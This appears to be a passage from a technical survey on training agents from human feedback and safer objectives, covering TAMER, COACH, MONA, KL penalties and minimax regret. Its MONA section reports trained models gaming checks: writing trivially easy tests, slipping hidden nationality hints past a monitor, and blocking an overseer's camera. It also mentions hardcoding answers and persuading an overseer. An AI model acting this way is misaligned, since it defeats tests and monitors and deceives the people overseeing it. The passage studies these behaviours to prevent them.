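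No known algorithm is guaranteed to learn the best joint behaviour in every assistance game. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) notes that computing this behaviour is intractable in general, and proposes learning methods for a subclass called communication games.

### Acting directly on human feedback

A person who watches a robot and presses a "good" or "bad" button usually takes into account where its actions are leading. In that case the feedback is already a judgement of long-run quality, and the robot can act on it directly. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, built the TAMER framework on this idea:

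1. The agent keeps a model Ĥ(s, a), which predicts the feedback for each action in each state.
2. It takes the action with the highest prediction.
3. When the trainer gives feedback, the agent moves its prediction for the recent actions towards it. If actions come too fast to judge one by one, it spreads the feedback over those from the last fraction of a second.

The agent never adds up future feedback, which amounts to setting γ = 0. Knox and Stone stress that Ĥ already determines what the agent does, so it isn't a replacement for the reward function.

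Nine people used TAMER to teach an agent Tetris by giving it feedback, and at least a quarter of them couldn't program. By the third game, the agent cleared about 66 lines per game. Methods that search for good policies without a trainer had learned nothing by then, but after thousands of games they cleared hundreds of thousands of lines per game. The trainers' knowledge of Tetris limited TAMER's final performance.

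*Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2014) describes later experiments in which agents did add up human feedback. Trainers tend to praise more than they criticize, so an agent can often collect more by going in circles than by finishing. Knox and Stone call this problem "positive circuits". For example, if a trainer gives the corridor robot 1 for each step right and 0 for each step left, it can collect 5.74 by going to cell 4 and then shuttling between cells 3 and 4 forever, but only 2.71 by finishing. Earlier researchers had mostly avoided this problem by using unusually low discount factors, apparently without noticing the pattern.

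Another remedy, from Knox and Stone, is to make the task continue after the goal. If the corridor robot reappears in cell 2 whenever it reaches an exit, always going right earns 1 at every step, and the return of 10 beats shuttling. The approach let agents learn successfully from human feedback with little discounting, though it was less reliable when the agent concentrated its planning on states near its current position.

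TAMER assumes that a trainer's feedback on an action doesn't depend on how well the agent has been doing. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) tested this with a virtual dog in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*. Participants twice watched the dog take a bad, acceptable or good route to a goal. Whichever route they had seen, the dog then took the acceptable one, and they rated its first step on a scale from −50 to 50.

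| Previous behaviour | Average rating of the same step |
|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 |
| Acceptable | −18.3 |
| Good | −10.8 |

People praised the step when it was an improvement and criticised it otherwise. Their feedback fits the advantage function of the agent's current policy, A^π, better than a fixed score. For example, going right from cell 3 of the corridor has an advantage of about 2 for a robot that chooses its direction by coin toss, and 0 for one that already goes right everywhere. A trainer who judges by advantage will therefore praise the robot less as it improves.

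MacGlashan and colleagues designed an algorithm, COACH, for such feedback. It takes the usual policy-gradient update and puts the trainer's feedback f in place of the estimated advantage:

change in the policy's parameters = η × f × ∇log π(a | s)

COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) converges to a local optimum if the human feedback equals the advantage. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) proves convergence for a version that also credits earlier actions.

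TAMER and COACH respond differently when a trainer gives less reward than before. MacGlashan and colleagues taught a small wheeled robot to stay still when it saw a ball, using many quick rewards, and to move forward when it saw a cylinder. When it saw both, it correctly stayed, and they gave it a single reward. Under TAMER, the robot then moved forward, because the single reward was lower than its prediction and so lowered that prediction. Under COACH, any positive reward makes an action more likely. COACH learned all five behaviours they tried, each in under two minutes, while TAMER learned only the three simpler ones. However, one of COACH's designers did the training, so an ordinary user might see a smaller difference.

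The main objection to both methods is that they are limited by the trainer's foresight. A trainer who can't predict an action's consequences will give misleading feedback, and the agent has no separate reward function to correct it.

### MONA: approval that the agent never adds up

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind turn this limit into a safety feature. In *MONA* (2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", an overseer scores each step partly by how useful it seems for the future. Training then maximises only the score of the current step:

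immediate reward + the overseer's approval

Ordinary reinforcement learning counts the rewards of all later steps toward each step, so it can reinforce an early step that sets up a later trick. MONA doesn't reinforce an early step for setting up a later trick unless the overseer approves of that early step.

The researchers compared the two methods, with the same rewards for each step, in three environments.

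| Environment | Intended behaviour | What ordinary training taught |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | Write thorough tests, then a program that passes them | Write correct but very easy tests, then a poor program |
| Loan applications | Summarise without the applicant's nationality, then decide | Hint at nationality in the summary, then use the hint |
| Grid with a camera | Push one box into a hole | Block the camera with a box, then push in both |

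In the loan task, nationality predicted the right answer perfectly in the artificial data, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The ordinarily trained model learned to describe the same finances more favourably for a Welsh applicant than for an English one, and the monitor didn't detect this. When the researchers changed only the nationality, that model's performance dropped sharply. The MONA model performed the same after the change and scored about as well as a model can without using nationality.

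In the coding task, MONA earned less measured reward but wrote programs that did better on hidden, high-quality tests. In the grid, each box adds 1 to the reward and each step subtracts 0.01, so without discounting, a second box raises the total if it takes fewer than 100 extra steps. A MONA agent did not block the camera, while agents that looked far enough ahead learned to do so. When the researchers added noise to the approval, the MONA agent solved the task less reliably. Having the agent look a few steps ahead could make up for the lost reliability without leading to tampering.

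These tests were deliberately simple. Both language tasks had only two steps and used Gemini 1.5 Flash, which is now long out of date. In the coding task, the researchers first had to tell the model to program badly so that training could improve its performance. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) reproduced the grid result.

MONA works only if the approval doesn't depend on what actually happens after the step. Replaying the whole episode and approving whatever scored well would recreate ordinary reinforcement learning. When the researchers approved each loan summary according to how well a separate, frozen model decided from it, the hints about nationality reappeared, because summaries with hints led to better-scoring decisions. The requirement also excludes step labels like those in *Math-Shepherd*, which come from completed solutions. The safest approval is a prediction of how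 the overseer would finish the task, but this limits the agent to plans that the overseer could carry out. Farquhar and colleagues usually prefer a prediction of how useful the step will be if the agent continues.

MONA's drawback is that the agent can't learn good plans that its overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues gave the example of AlphaGo's move 37 against Lee Sedol, which baffled experts before they recognised it as brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved of it. Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA for the systems of early 2025, because developers could still detect and correct those systems' tricks. MONA also doesn't prevent cheating within a single step, such as writing the expected answers into a program or persuading the overseer that a bad step is good. It only removes an incentive from training, so a model that already seeks reward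 for other reasons might still plan a trick.

### Putting the judgement in the objective

Designers can also leave the reward function as it is and limit how hard, or in what way, the agent pursues it.

With a constraint, the designer doesn't have to decide how much reward would justify a given amount of harm. Someone still has to specify what counts as harm, though, and a designer who forgot to penalize lava in the reward function would probably also forget to add a constraint against it.

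A penalty for leaving trusted behaviour, such as the KL penalty for language models, doesn't require anybody to list the dangers. It keeps the policy close to a reference model, where the reward model is more likely to be accurate. How much it protects depends on the size of the reward error. Suppose the reference model gives a harmful response with probability one in a million, and the reward model scores that response 10 points above all others. The optimal policy gives the harmful response about 2% of the time with a penalty weight of β = 1, and 99.8% of the time with β = 0.5. A heavier penalty would be safer, but it would also prevent more of the improvements that training is meant to produce.

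The objective can also determine how much rare situations count. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) considers training in which the intended goal and a simpler one nearly always lead to the same behavior. For example, suppose the rewards of the corridor's exits are swapped in one training run out of 1,000, and a sign shows when they are swapped. A robot that ignores the sign and always goes right loses 9.19 in return in a swapped corridor, but 0.009 on average. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best average return could therefore produce this robot.

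Minimax regret instead judges a policy by its largest expected regret over the possible mixes of training environments. The robot that ignores the sign has a maximum expected regret of 9.19. The paper proves that, under its assumptions, any policy close to the minimax optimum avoids this kind of misgeneralisation, while the usual average allows it. The method assumes that the reward function is also correct in rare situations, and it can't protect against situations that training never includes.

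### What people must specify again

If someone locks the door to cell 5, the reward for entering the cell stays correct, but praise for going right from cell 4 becomes wrong. A robot that acts directly on that praise will push the door until its trainer notices. However, this kind of praise can also protect against tricks that nobody foresaw, because it leaves less of the planning to a program.

The table lists what people may have to supply again, assuming that programs recompute policies and values automatically. "The policy changes" means the agent starts to behave differently, and "beliefs" are the person's beliefs about how the world works.

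| Design | If the dynamics change | If the policy changes | If the human's beliefs change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed reward, written | Nothing, if it rewards only ends | Nothing | Rewards for means to an end |
| Fixed reward, learned | Judgements of newly possible behaviour | Judgements of the new behaviour | Judgements that relied on the old beliefs |
| Inverse reward design | Answers about things missing from the test environment | Nothing | The written reward, if the designer misjudged the test |
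| Assistance game | The model of the human, if people act differently | The model of the human, if people adapt to the assistant | The model of the human |
| TAMER | Feedback on actions with new consequences | Nothing in theory, but people's standards shift | Feedback that relied on the old beliefs |
| COACH | Feedback on actions with new consequences | Feedback, throughout training | Feedback that relied on the old beliefs |
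| MONA | Approval of steps with new consequences | Approval, if it depends on how the agent will continue | Approval that relied on the old beliefs |
| Constraints | Limits that are now too strict or too loose | Nothing | Limits based on the old estimates of risk |
| Penalty for leaving trusted behaviour | The reference policy, if it is no longer safe | Nothing, unless developers reset the reference | The reference policy, if people no longer trust it |
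| Minimax regret | The set of training environments | Nothing | The set of training environments, if people expect new situations |
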